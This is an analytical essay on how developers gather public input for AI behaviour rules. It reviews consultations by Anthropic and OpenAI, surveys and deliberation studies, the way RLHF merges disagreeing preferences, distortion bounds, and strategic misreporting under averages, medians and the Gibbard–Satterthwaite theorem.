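Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. According to a Russian-language summary, Anthropic intends these discussions to influence Claude's constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviour it tests for. One discussion, about mentors who act as an outside conscience, inspired an experiment in which Claude had a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments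 at key moments.

Such conversations can produce ideas that no survey would, but they can't show how common a view is. Clergy don't necessarily share their congregations' views, and no one represents people who belong to none of the groups.

Anthropic also invited Claude users to say how they use AI, what they hope for from it and what they fear. Nearly 81,000 people took part, in 159 countries according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page states that the team behind such research uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour, but doesn't identify which changes came from these interviews. The participants were all Claude users who chose to reply, so their large number does little to make the results accurate for whole populations.

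OpenAI's current rules are more directly linked to a public exercise. In February 2025 the company said it had been running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and that it wanted much broader input. The ranking exercise followed that August, and OpenAI promised to include the changes it had adopted in the next release of the Model Spec. In March 2026 it said it was still investing in collective alignment as a way to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

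On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a substantial rewrite of its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents a document organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Two accounts of the announcement, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), mention no new survey or panel behind the choice of values.

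The public's contribution to the new Spec therefore seems to be whatever remains of the 2025 changes, which may be quite a lot. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an earlier version and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice, with the firmest prohibitions unchanged. But OpenAI moved and reworded many passages and retired most of its detailed style guidance, so tracing any one change would mean comparing the versions line by line.

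OpenAI's retired guidance shows how much the company decides alone. It included sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious. OpenAI treated these as matters of style, but Mowshowitz thinks they are much more than that and would have given them more weight. A public exercise could inform this kind of disagreement, because the question is what character people want a chatbot to have, which takes no technical knowledge to answer.

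Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance the new Spec strikes. Anyone may reply, but most replies will come from people who follow the company's announcements and care enough to read a long document. They may well find mistakes and bad examples, but OpenAI can't learn from their replies whether most of its users would accept the five values, or would rank them in the same order when two conflict.

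## AI policies and statements tested on people who did not write them

OpenAI could find out whether most people accept its five values by showing them to a new random sample of the public and asking. This is the most direct check on acceptance, because the answer doesn't depend on how the values were chosen. If 85% of a good new sample endorses the final text, about 85% of the public does too, even if the first group was unrepresentative or a moderator or language model misstated its views.

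For the same reason, passing the test is not evidence that the consultation helped. An employee working alone might have written an equally successful rule in an afternoon.

### What a good test needs

Policies and statements have to be tested on new people, because participants tend to think well of a result they helped to shape, and their votes make the winning statements look more popular than they are.

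The new sample should be random, or at least matched to the population, because self-selection can distort it just as it can distort the first. If both samples come from the same online panel and its members like AI more than the public does, the two samples may give similar results that are both wrong about the country.

People also agree easily with sentences that sound reasonable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that support for abstract AI principles may consist of "non-attitudes", answers to questions that people have never seriously considered. It suggests testing two wordings of the same principle, such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". If support depends heavily on the wording, it is weak evidence of what people value. Researchers would have to choose the pairs carefully, since even these two are not quite equivalent. A chatbot can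 withhold something without deceiving anyone.

A stronger safeguard is to test the public's rule against rival texts, including one written without public input, such as the company's existing rule. If 78% of people endorse the public's rule and 77% endorse the company's, both are acceptable and the consultation has added little. Small differences are hard to detect when each person sees only one rule. With 1,000 people split evenly between two rules, and support for both around 75%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 percentage points. Asking everyone to choose between the two rules usually makes a preference easier to detect with the same number of people.

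Researchers also have to decide what to tell people beforehand. If people get no briefing, the test measures their current opinion, and a rule that came out of a long deliberation could fail even if nothing went wrong in the deliberation. Briefing half the sample would show how much the result depends on what people are told.

### Three policies for AI assistants

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the most complete tests, done while OpenAI was funding experiments in democratic input to AI. The researchers wrote policies on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccines. For each policy, they recruited three samples of Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

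The first sample, of 250 or 300 people, took part in a collective dialogue, a structured text discussion on the platform Remesh. Participants read about the issue and answered open questions, such as what an AI should do when there is no medical consensus about a vaccine. They then voted on some of each other's answers.

If 300 people each write one answer, there are about 90,000 possible votes, and each person has time for only a few. Remesh predicts the rest by combining a language model with a latent factor model, which describes each person and answer with a few numbers learned from the votes people cast. Unlike the averages that Polis uses, these predictions differ from person to person, which should make them more accurate. But the agreement figures are partly forecasts. If the model makes a minority look more typical than it is, some answers will seem more widely shared than they are.

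The researchers ranked the answers by their lowest support in any demographic group, a measure they call bridging agreement. An answer supported by 80% of Democrats, 75% of independents and 60% of Republicans would have a bridging agreement of 60% across parties. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, turned the highest-ranked answers into 30 to 40 draft clauses. The software scored each clause by multiplying the bridging agreement of its best supporting answer by an estimate of how well that answer justified the clause. In one example, a bridging agreement of 0.6 and a justification estimate of 0.8 gave a score of 0.48. The team then picked 7 to 15 clauses by hand.

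Experts from the team's contacts suggested improvements. A second sample of 250 or 300 people commented on the revised policy and gave reasons for and against it. The team then revised it again. Finally, the team recruited a third sample of 1,000 people to vote.

| Policy | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Lowest of 19 demographic groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 78% | 72% | 74% | 70% |
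| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 85% | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 78% | 87% | 76% | 72% | 72% |

These figures are high for a divisive subject like vaccines. The process took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000 per policy, so cost is unlikely to explain why OpenAI's 2025 proposals never got such a vote.

The voters first read about AI assistants, the issue and how the policy was developed. They then saw the policy alongside the second sample's reasons for and against it, voted on each clause, and said whether they supported the policy as a whole. The session outline includes no rival policy, so the figures show how many briefed people would accept this policy, but not whether they would have preferred another.

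The order of the questions may also have raised support. Konya and colleagues asked about the whole policy before and after people voted on its clauses, and support was higher afterwards every time. They take this as basic evidence of deliberation, but someone who has just approved ten clauses in a row may find it awkward to reject the policy. The published totals probably include this rise, since the outline puts the overall vote last.

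Support also depended on wording or context. A doctor had suggested telling the AI which medical sources to trust most, ranking them from medical societies' guidelines down to individual doctors' opinions. The resulting clause got 64% support in the medical policy, the second lowest of its 11 clauses. Almost the same ranking got 73% in the vaccine policy, where the clause began by telling the AI to use trusted, accredited sources. With samples this large, a nine-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

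A bigger problem is that the people who voted on the medical policy were less wary of AI than Americans overall. Of these voters, 26% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% of Americans in a Pew survey from the same year. Opinions about AI were closely related to support for the policy.

| View of AI | Share of Americans (Pew) | Share of voters | Supported the medical policy |
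|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 10% | 31% | 87% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 36% | 43% | 78% |
| More concerned than excited | 52% | 26% | 54% |

Weighting the voters to match Pew's figures lowers support from 75% to about 66%. Konya and colleagues estimate that true support could be up to 10% lower than they measured. A clear majority would remain, but the claim that support is at least 70% in every group holds only for the groups they chose. They divided people by age, gender, religion, race, education and party, and none of these divisions isolated the group with 54% support, which contains about half the country. Anyone who reports the lowest support for an AI rule across groups should include groups based on people's views of AI.

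### Five statements instead of one

On some questions, no single text will satisfy nearly everyone, so a short list of statements can work better. Fish and colleagues designed their method to produce such lists, and in August 2024 they tried it on abortion.

The researchers recruited 100 Americans, matched to the population on gender and 2020 vote, and asked them to describe their views on abortion in detail. GPT-4o helped turn the answers into five statements. Three were that abortion should be legal as a woman's own decision, and one was that it should be illegal in most cases. The fifth was that abortion should not be used as a form of birth control but was acceptable after rape or incest or when the mother's life was in danger.

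Another 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their own view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). As a baseline, they also rated five statements that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt containing all of the first group's answers.

The researchers used these ratings to assign 20 people to each statement on a list, choosing the assignment that gave the highest average rating. For their own list, that average was 5.31. Of the 100 people, 84 had given their assigned statement one of the top two ratings, and only one had rated it below "well", the middle of the scale. For the baseline list, the average was 5.15, and 78 people had given their assigned statement one of the top two ratings.

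The average of 5.31 out of 6 is weaker evidence of near-universal approval than it seems, because much of it comes from the matching. If someone rated five statements at random on this scale, their highest rating would average 5.27. The real ratings were far from random. For instance, the people matched with the anti-abortion statement were very critical of all three statements that supported legal abortion. Those three were also so alike that people effectively had fewer than five choices, but the highest of several ratings will still nearly always be high.

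The baseline list had the same advantage, so the comparison between the lists is more informative than either average. The gap was 0.16 points, which could be chance with only 100 raters. Fish and colleagues also looked for groups that each list had neglected, meaning people who all rated a statement on the other list higher than any of them had rated their assigned one. The largest such group had five members for their own list and nine for the baseline, both well short of the 20 needed to be entitled to a statement.

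Approving the best of five statements is very different from accepting one rule for everyone. Suppose a country is split into five equal groups, and each gives its own statement a 6 and the other four a 0. Scored by each person's highest rating, the list of five gets a perfect average of 6, although each statement averages 1.2 across the whole country. In the abortion study, the average rating across all ten statements was 2.74.

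A list like this helps a chatbot describe what people think about abortion, but it is less useful for deciding how the chatbot should treat a user who asks for help getting one, because the developer has to choose some default. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision in a model's constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreement stays on record. Tests on new samples of people could help sort the provisions. A provision that most people in every group endorse is a candidate for "settled", while a question is contested if only a list of opposing statements does well.

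A follow-up study, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), extended the method but did not test it on people. It limited the total length of the list and let larger groups have more of the words. The researchers applied this version to reviews of medicines and to comments from 41 participants in the Bowling Green consultation. GPT-4o estimated how well the statements would represent each reviewer or participant, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers say that asking people would have been ideal but was not feasible with these datasets.

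By this measure, the new version had the highest average on every dataset. On Bowling Green it scored 3.54, compared with 3.06 for the best of four alternatives. To avoid favouring their own method, the researchers scored the lists with a different set of instructions from the one that had helped to select the statements. Both sets were supposed to predict the same people's opinions, but their ratings were only weakly correlated, so at least one must often have been wrong. On reviews of an obesity drug, a list that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any of the reviews scored 3.15, not far below the new version's 3.39. A text may represent people fairly well even if nobody has consulted them, so it is useful to compare results with a baseline.

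### Whole constitutions and single principles

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gave people a choice between two AI constitutions. The first had ten principles. Half came from the reasons paid raters had given for preferring one chatbot answer to another, and half from what people in the PRISM dataset had said they wanted from AI in general. The second constitution came from an earlier method, in which a language model is given only the raters' choices and has to infer principles that might explain them.

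Bell and colleagues recruited 101 new people in the United States. They showed 51 of them both constitutions side by side.

| Question | Constitution with reasons | Rival | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which do you prefer for governing AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which could a diverse community more reasonably accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

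The sample was only 51 people, but if it were random, a clear majority of the public (between about 69% and 91%) would personally prefer the constitution with reasons.

The other 50 people each rated six single principles, three from each list, without seeing a whole constitution. As a group, they showed no significant preference for either source. The rival's principles received slightly higher average personal agreement (4.57 out of 5, compared with 4.44) and scored significantly higher on fairness.

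The content of the rival list probably explains this. Nearly all of its ten principles are about giving clear, detailed and relevant answers. Few people would object to any of them, but the list leaves out truthfulness, harm and bias. People can notice these omissions only when they read the whole list, not when they rate a single principle such as "Directly answer the user's specific request", which had the highest score of all 20. Factual accuracy was the most common reason people gave for choosing between the constitutions, but the principle of offering factual and accurate information ranked only tenth when people rated principles one at a time.

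This is a problem for any project that collects votes on separate statements, including Anthropic's. People can accept each rule on a list while the list as a whole has a serious gap that their votes don't reveal. A final test should therefore show people the complete document, or at least a fair summary.

The baseline was also weak. It lacked both the raters' reasons and the general statements from PRISM, so the experiment can't show which one made the difference. Bell and colleagues did not compare their constitution with one that a company uses. They describe the method's results as candidates that the people affected still need to discuss and ratify.

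They also trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers judged that 11% of the answers from the model trained on their constitution contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% for the other model. Because many of the prompts were offensive, they did not show the answers to survey participants, who judged only the text of the constitutions.

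### "For me" and "for everyone"

Bell and colleagues asked separately about personal preference and the US population because the answers can differ. Someone might want blunt medical answers for themselves but gentler ones for a frightened teenager. The question about the population seems more relevant when a developer is setting rules for a model that everyone uses.

In this study, the totals were almost identical, at 41 and 40 out of 51. They do not show how many individuals changed their answer, since switches in opposite directions would cancel out. But the choice was so lopsided that large differences were unlikely. The reasons changed more than the choices. People mentioned fairness in 13 explanations of their choice for the population and seven of their personal choice, and tone in nine and five. A rule on erotica or political persuasion would be a better test, because people may well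 want more freedom for themselves than for strangers.

The question about the population is also ambiguous. It could mean "Which rules would be best for everyone?" or "Which rules would most people accept?" A person who thinks the public is too relaxed about privacy might answer the first with a strict rule and the second with a lenient one. Researchers can learn what most people accept by adding up the answers to the personal question, rather than asking people to guess. The population question is more useful for finding out what people think is right for others, so researchers should word it to ask that.

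### Questions that force a choice

No developer seems to have published a test in which a fresh sample of the public rejected one of its rules. Some bad results may have gone unpublished. But few developers have run such tests, and a rule is unlikely to fail when people are asked to approve agreeable wording without being offered an alternative. Even the least popular clause in Konya and colleagues' three policies had 63% support.

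Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They were developing AI agents that discuss policy on people's behalf, and began with simulated people. In 1,000 trial discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents, the participants agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The simulated people were also easily satisfied with the resulting policies. Language models may be more agreeable than humans, but real people also gave high approval in the surveys, which suggests that the wording of policies is part of the cause.

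The researchers therefore switched from written policies to budgets. Each group had to divide an entire budget among four priorities. For privacy, the priorities included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance. Giving more to one priority meant giving less to another, and the results varied more.

Researchers can also use budgets to measure how far a result is from what a person wanted. Anthis and colleagues add up the differences between the person's budget and the group's, halve the total and subtract the result from 100 to get a similarity score. If a person wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group decides on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, and half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80.

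In the main experiment, 746 people tried three ways of setting a budget for AI safety. Most preferred to take part in the discussion themselves, but they liked being represented by an agent more than giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. They all judged procedures they had just used, not budgets drawn up by others.

The same task would work well as a fresh-sample test. Researchers could ask new people how they would divide the money before showing them anything, then measure how close the group's budget came to their answers. An equal split would be a demanding baseline, because it needs no consultation and is rarely very far from what anyone wants. If the group's budget were no closer than an equal split, it would have failed in a way that a vote of approval could easily have missed.

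## Differences between countries and groups that a single target hides

A group's budget can match its members' average preference and still suit none of them. If half the public would spend 80% of a fund on privacy and 20% on safety research, and the other half would do the reverse, an even split matches the average. But its similarity score with each person is only 70. An alignment target can fail in the same way if people disagree about how AI should behave and training merges their answers.

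### What people ask for in their own words

PRISM, a 2024 dataset, was an early attempt to record such disagreements. Its 1,500 participants were English-speaking online workers from 75 countries. They talked with chatbots and described in a few sentences how an AI model should always behave. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, researchers at Oxford sorted these descriptions by the values they mentioned.

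| Behaviour | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Wanted the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being truthful | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Being friendly and caring | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Being polite | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Keeping people from danger | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| Adapting to the user or situation | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Seeming human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Having guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

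People wrote about 40 words each on whatever came to mind first, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may still want it. The table is therefore a better guide to what divides people than to how many hold each view. A third of those who mentioned human-like behaviour didn't want it. Some people asked for emotional support, while others found it creepy when a chatbot sounds human. Some wanted guardrails to protect against harm, and others saw them as censorship.

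Almost everyone who mentioned influence wanted the model to stay neutral, but they disagreed about which way models lean. Some complained of a white, male, Eurocentric viewpoint and others of a "woke" one. A change that the first group thought reduced bias could therefore seem to the second group to increase it.

Some groups also asked for different things. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than others to ask for friendliness. People with graduate degrees were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and people from German-speaking Europe and its neighbours were 21 points more likely to ask for caution, such as admitting uncertainty. The researchers searched for differences without predicting which they would find, and two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately, so these results need testing on new data.

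### Disagreement inside each country

A larger study by Meta, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose between actual answers. YouGov ran the survey and matched each country's sample to its population on traits including age, gender, education and region.

Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts with four possible answers each. For most prompts, two answers took opposite sides on one of two dimensions that researchers use to compare values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. A third answer was balanced, and the fourth came from one of Meta's models.

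In all five countries, people's choices clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Chance explains some of this spread. If the prompts covered the two dimensions equally, each person saw only about seven prompts per dimension. With so few prompts, someone who picked at random among the three written answers would end up more than 0.2 from the midpoint of a 0-to-1 scale about a quarter of the time.

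Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models nearly always favoured secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. Newer models may differ, but the finding exposes a weakness in the usual way of collecting preferences, where people choose among answers that a model has written.

If a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people would want the chatbot to draw on the user's faith, and others would want a secular reply. If people can choose only among secular answers, nobody can express the first preference, however representative the sample. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. OpenAI took a similar precaution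 in its 19-country exercise.

Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% of PRISM's 27,172. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see directly how much people disagree about a particular answer.

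### Agreement and disagreement across countries

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues cover far more countries but provide less information about each. The organisation's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, while its review of the year, *Democracy and AI*, reports six rounds with over 10,000. The organisation says one round had 1,000 participants from around 70 countries, or about 14 per country. Even with random samples, the standard error for each country would be 13 percentage points.

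The review reports that people across cultures worried about fairness and misinformation, wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, wanted a way to challenge them, and supported limits on personal AI agents. The review also reports that preferences differed by region and culture, but doesn't describe the differences. The index gives only combined figures, such as 73% support for actively discouraging children from becoming attached to AI. People were more divided about adults, with 54% accepting AI companions for lonely people and 17% accepting AI romantic partners.

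Two other surveys each compare seven countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports strong support for regulating AI in all seven, although the strength of people's preferences varied. There was less agreement about using AI for emotional support. In *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), people in Britain and the United States viewed it more favourably than people in mainland Europe, and the Dutch were the least favourable.

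*CompanionSim* (2026) found that when a chatbot behaved like a companion, people in four countries changed their ratings of it in much the same way, but from different starting levels. Ratings were highest in Nigeria and about the same in Britain and the United States. A developer could use one country's results to predict which way companion-like behaviour would move opinion in another, but not whether people there would like the chatbot.

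### Claude users and the American public

People who use AI may also want different things from people who don't. Anthropic ran two large studies at the end of 2025 that reached different populations. In *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed Claude users. The Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026) surveyed Americans, including people who never use AI.

| | Claude users | American public |
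|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80,508 users in 159 countries who accepted an open invitation | 51,993 members of YouGov's online panel aged 16 or over, weighted to match the population |
| Question about hopes | What AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand | Their top three from a list of 17 |
| Leading hopes | Better work (19%), personal growth and wellbeing (14%), managing daily life (14%) | Curing diseases (48%), helping people with disabilities (36%), technological progress and an easier life (23% each) |
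| Question about fears | Open question | Worry about each of 20 possible harms |
| Leading fears | Unreliability (27%), jobs and the economy (22%), loss of human autonomy (22%) | Job losses (64%), dependence on AI for thinking (56%), misinformation (52%) |

Differences in method may partly explain why users seem to want help with their careers while the public seems to want cures for cancer. The interviewer asked what AI would do "for you", which invites a personal answer, while the survey offered curing diseases as an option. Claude also put each interviewee's hopes into a single category, whereas survey respondents had three choices. Only 9% of interviewees gave a change in society as their main hope, though many of those talked about health care.

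The questions probably also explain much of the gap on job losses, because people are more likely to say they worry about something when they see it on a list than to bring it up themselves. In the survey, 54% of Americans who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, while 25% of the North American Claude users raised jobs or the economy in their interviews. Both groups used AI, but people who accept an invitation from Anthropic may be more enthusiastic about it than other users.

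Comparisons within the survey are more reliable because everyone answered the same questions. Among people who didn't use AI, 70% worried about job losses, 16 points more than among people who used it daily at work. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was only five points. Balancing a sample by party would therefore do little to make up for the missing views of people without experience of AI, whom Anthropic's 2023 constitution project tried to screen out. Experience mattered much less for views on regulation. Among people who used AI daily both at work and at home, 74% wanted the government involved, compared with 71% of the public.

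The interviews allow comparisons between regions, though each region's Claude users are self-selected. Surveillance and privacy worried 17% of interviewees in Western Europe and 7% in East Asia, where people were more concerned about losing the ability to think for themselves. Claude rated 36% of Western European interviewees as negative about AI overall, compared with 24% in sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic suggests that early adopters may be especially enthusiastic in places where fewer people use AI.

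Neither study asked people to judge particular answers, so neither could directly supply an alignment target. In the interviews, which came closest, 12% of users worried that AI was too restricted and 11% worried that it was too agreeable.

### Pooling two groups into one reward

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works like the second stage of Constitutional AI, except that humans rather than an AI choose between the answers. Even when people disagree, the usual scoring model (the reward model) gives each answer a single score.

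Suppose a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of a weak business plan. The chatbot can criticise the plan bluntly, encourage the user, mix criticism with encouragement, or refuse to judge. The public consists of two groups, and every rater compares pairs of these responses.

| Response | Rank in the 60% group | Rank in the 40% group | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt criticism | 1 | 4 | 60% |
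| Encouragement | 3 | 1 | 60% |
| Mixture | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Refusal | 4 | 3 | 13% |

The mixture gets the highest reward, although neither group ranks it first. It loses to blunt criticism 60% to 40%, but beats encouragement by the same margin and wins every comparison with a refusal.

If the refusal is removed from the options, blunt criticism becomes the winner, with 60% of its comparisons won, against 50% for the mixture and 40% for encouragement. The developer's decision to include a response that nobody ranks above third would therefore change how the chatbot behaves.

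In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that this happens generally. Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the standard reward model ranks answers by their average chance of beating another answer. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that usually awards points for each place in a ranking. The cause is what they call hidden context, which is information that affects the raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's group.

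Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to university. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less often. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may miss out on money they need. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that developers can see where hidden disagreement may be affecting the result.

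### How much satisfaction training can lose

The mixture may still be the best response to the business plan. If everyone rates their first choice 10 and the mixture 9, the mixture averages 9, while blunt criticism averages 6 because the 40% group gives it 0. If everyone instead rates the mixture 2, its average falls to 2, while blunt criticism still averages 6. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only rankings can't distinguish them.

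Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad this problem can get. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. When comparing answers x and y, a person chooses x with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where u is the person's utility and β measures how reliably choices follow preferences. At β = 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 chooses x 99% of the time. If the gap is only 0.2, the figure falls to 73%.

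Distortion is again a worst-case ratio, here the highest average utility that any model could achieve divided by that of the trained model. If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. The guarantee gets worse as people's choices become more consistent, because the totals then reflect less of how strongly people feel. When choices are noisy, the totals partly reflect strength of feeling because people who hardly care choose almost at random and mostly cancel one another out, whereas when choices are perfectly consistent, a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

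Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this limit. It looks for an answer, or a random mix of answers, that no other mix would beat on average in direct comparisons. For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad, even when it can choose any answer. Developers usually keep a model close to its starting version during training. With this constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing the pairs of answers to compare, it has no upper limit.

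These worst cases don't show how much satisfaction real chatbots lose. Nash learning doesn't protect minorities either. In the business plan example, if everyone chose consistently, it would always select blunt criticism, which beats each alternative 60% to 40%, and the 40% group would get its last choice every time.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a single model serves different types of people best if it learns from the average of their rewards. Calculating that average requires more information about the raters than anonymous comparisons provide, though even a little information helps.

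### From principles to cases

PRISM's participants described several kinds of truthfulness, so averaging people's answers can be a problem even for honesty, the most obvious candidate for a value everyone shares. Some participants wanted claims backed by reliable sources or expert consensus. Others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. A chatbot that gives the medical consensus on whether a vaccine is safe could satisfy the first group but seem evasive or biased to the others. In one PRISM conversation, a user took factually correct replies about COVID-19 vaccines for propaganda.

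People may also fail to recognise the quality they asked for. The Oxford researchers checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained errors. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows how training on people's choices could make a chatbot less truthful even if everyone wanted the truth.

Other values have the same problem. The researchers cite a study in which people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan all wanted AI in education to be accessible. The Nigerians meant that its output should be good, while the Germans and Japanese meant that it should adapt to the individual. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) gives the example of someone who defends a polluting factory as good for the community because it brings jobs. An opponent could also appeal to the good of the community.

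There is also evidence that agreement can hold in specific cases. OpenAI's participants, who ranked actual answers, mostly agreed with its Model Spec on honesty. The Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives what makes an AI system politically biased. It produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging answers, with over 70% consensus across the political groups. This is encouraging because people who all favor neutrality could easily have disagreed about which answers are neutral.

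Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether people's support for a principle predicts their choices in specific cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests using forced trade-offs. Researchers could ask people whether a chatbot should be honest and whether it should be kind, then have them choose between a frank answer and a comforting one. If nearly everyone endorsed both principles but people split evenly between the answers, a developer would know that support for the principles hadn't settled what the chatbot should do.

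*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes having participants in a consultation decide how principles apply in particular situations, including some where the principles conflict. Their decisions could show a model which principle should come first.

### Different answers for different people

A developer could also use a list of statements, as in *Generative Social Choice*, instead of seeking one answer. A chatbot could then present several positions, though it would still need a default for how to act.

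Another option is to have several defaults. In the business plan example, everyone would get their first choice if the chatbot criticised the plans of the 60% group and encouraged the rest. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how to learn such defaults when groups overlap. A user might be a parent, a nurse and a Kenyan, and ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, too many to train on separately. Their method needs only one comparison per person and, given enough people, achieves for every group at once the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved.

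The amount of data the method needs grows only slowly with the number of groups, but smaller groups require more data. Reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of the population takes about 50 times as many participants overall as for one that makes up half. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the method reduced distortion in the worst-served group to 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

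Group membership also has to predict what people want. Otherwise, the guarantee is no better than for a single default. Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement inside each country, which suggests that nationality alone would be a weak predictor. Coffee is also an easy case because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else. A chatbot that helps a user write political propaganda or harass a neighbour affects people who never chose its settings.

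"Personalisation within bounds", a proposal by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, deals with these differences by letting people adjust a model only as far as their community's rules allow. Many PRISM participants already thought this way, asking, for instance, that a chatbot never use abusive language unless the user requested it. A setting could resolve much of the disagreement over how human a chatbot should sound, although the developer would still have to choose a default for people who never change it. But someone has to set the limits for everyone in the community, and guardrails were among the subjects PRISM participants disagreed on most.

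## Strategic answers when the stakes and numbers grow

People who care what limits a community sets on everyone's chatbot may be tempted to answer tactically instead of frankly. Most of the evidence so far rests on the assumption that they answer frankly, and participants in a small study have little reason not to. They get the same fee whatever they answer, rarely know how the researchers will combine the answers, and don't expect much to change as a result.

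People have a reason to answer strategically once a developer announces that the answers will steer a product used by millions. A drug company would gain from influencing which medical sources a chatbot trusts, and a political party from influencing what counts as balance. Outsiders need to know the method to audit it, but knowing it also helps people influence the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of research on machine-learned voting rules, treats raters as strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers.

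### Averages and medians

Suppose ten people are choosing how cautious a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Nine want 4 and one wants 8. If everyone answers honestly and the developer takes the average, the result is 4.4. If the person who wants 8 reports 10 instead, the result rises to 4.6, which is closer to what that person wants.

The other nine can misreport their preferences too. If each reports 3.33, the average returns to 4, which is what they want. The developer then has a setting that suits the majority, but every recorded answer is false, so the data can't show how many people wanted something else.

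The median is the middle answer when the developer sorts them in order. Here it is 4 whether the last person reports 8 or 10. People whose favourite setting is above the median can move it only by reporting a setting below it, which would push the result further from what they want. This works as long as everyone prefers settings closer to their own favourite. It can fail if someone wants either no warnings or very thorough ones and dislikes anything in between.

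### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that strategic voting is a problem for almost every voting rule. Their result covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance, where at least three options can win and people may rank the options in any order. Under any such rule, either one person is a dictator, whose first choice always wins, or someone can sometimes get a better result by ranking the options dishonestly.

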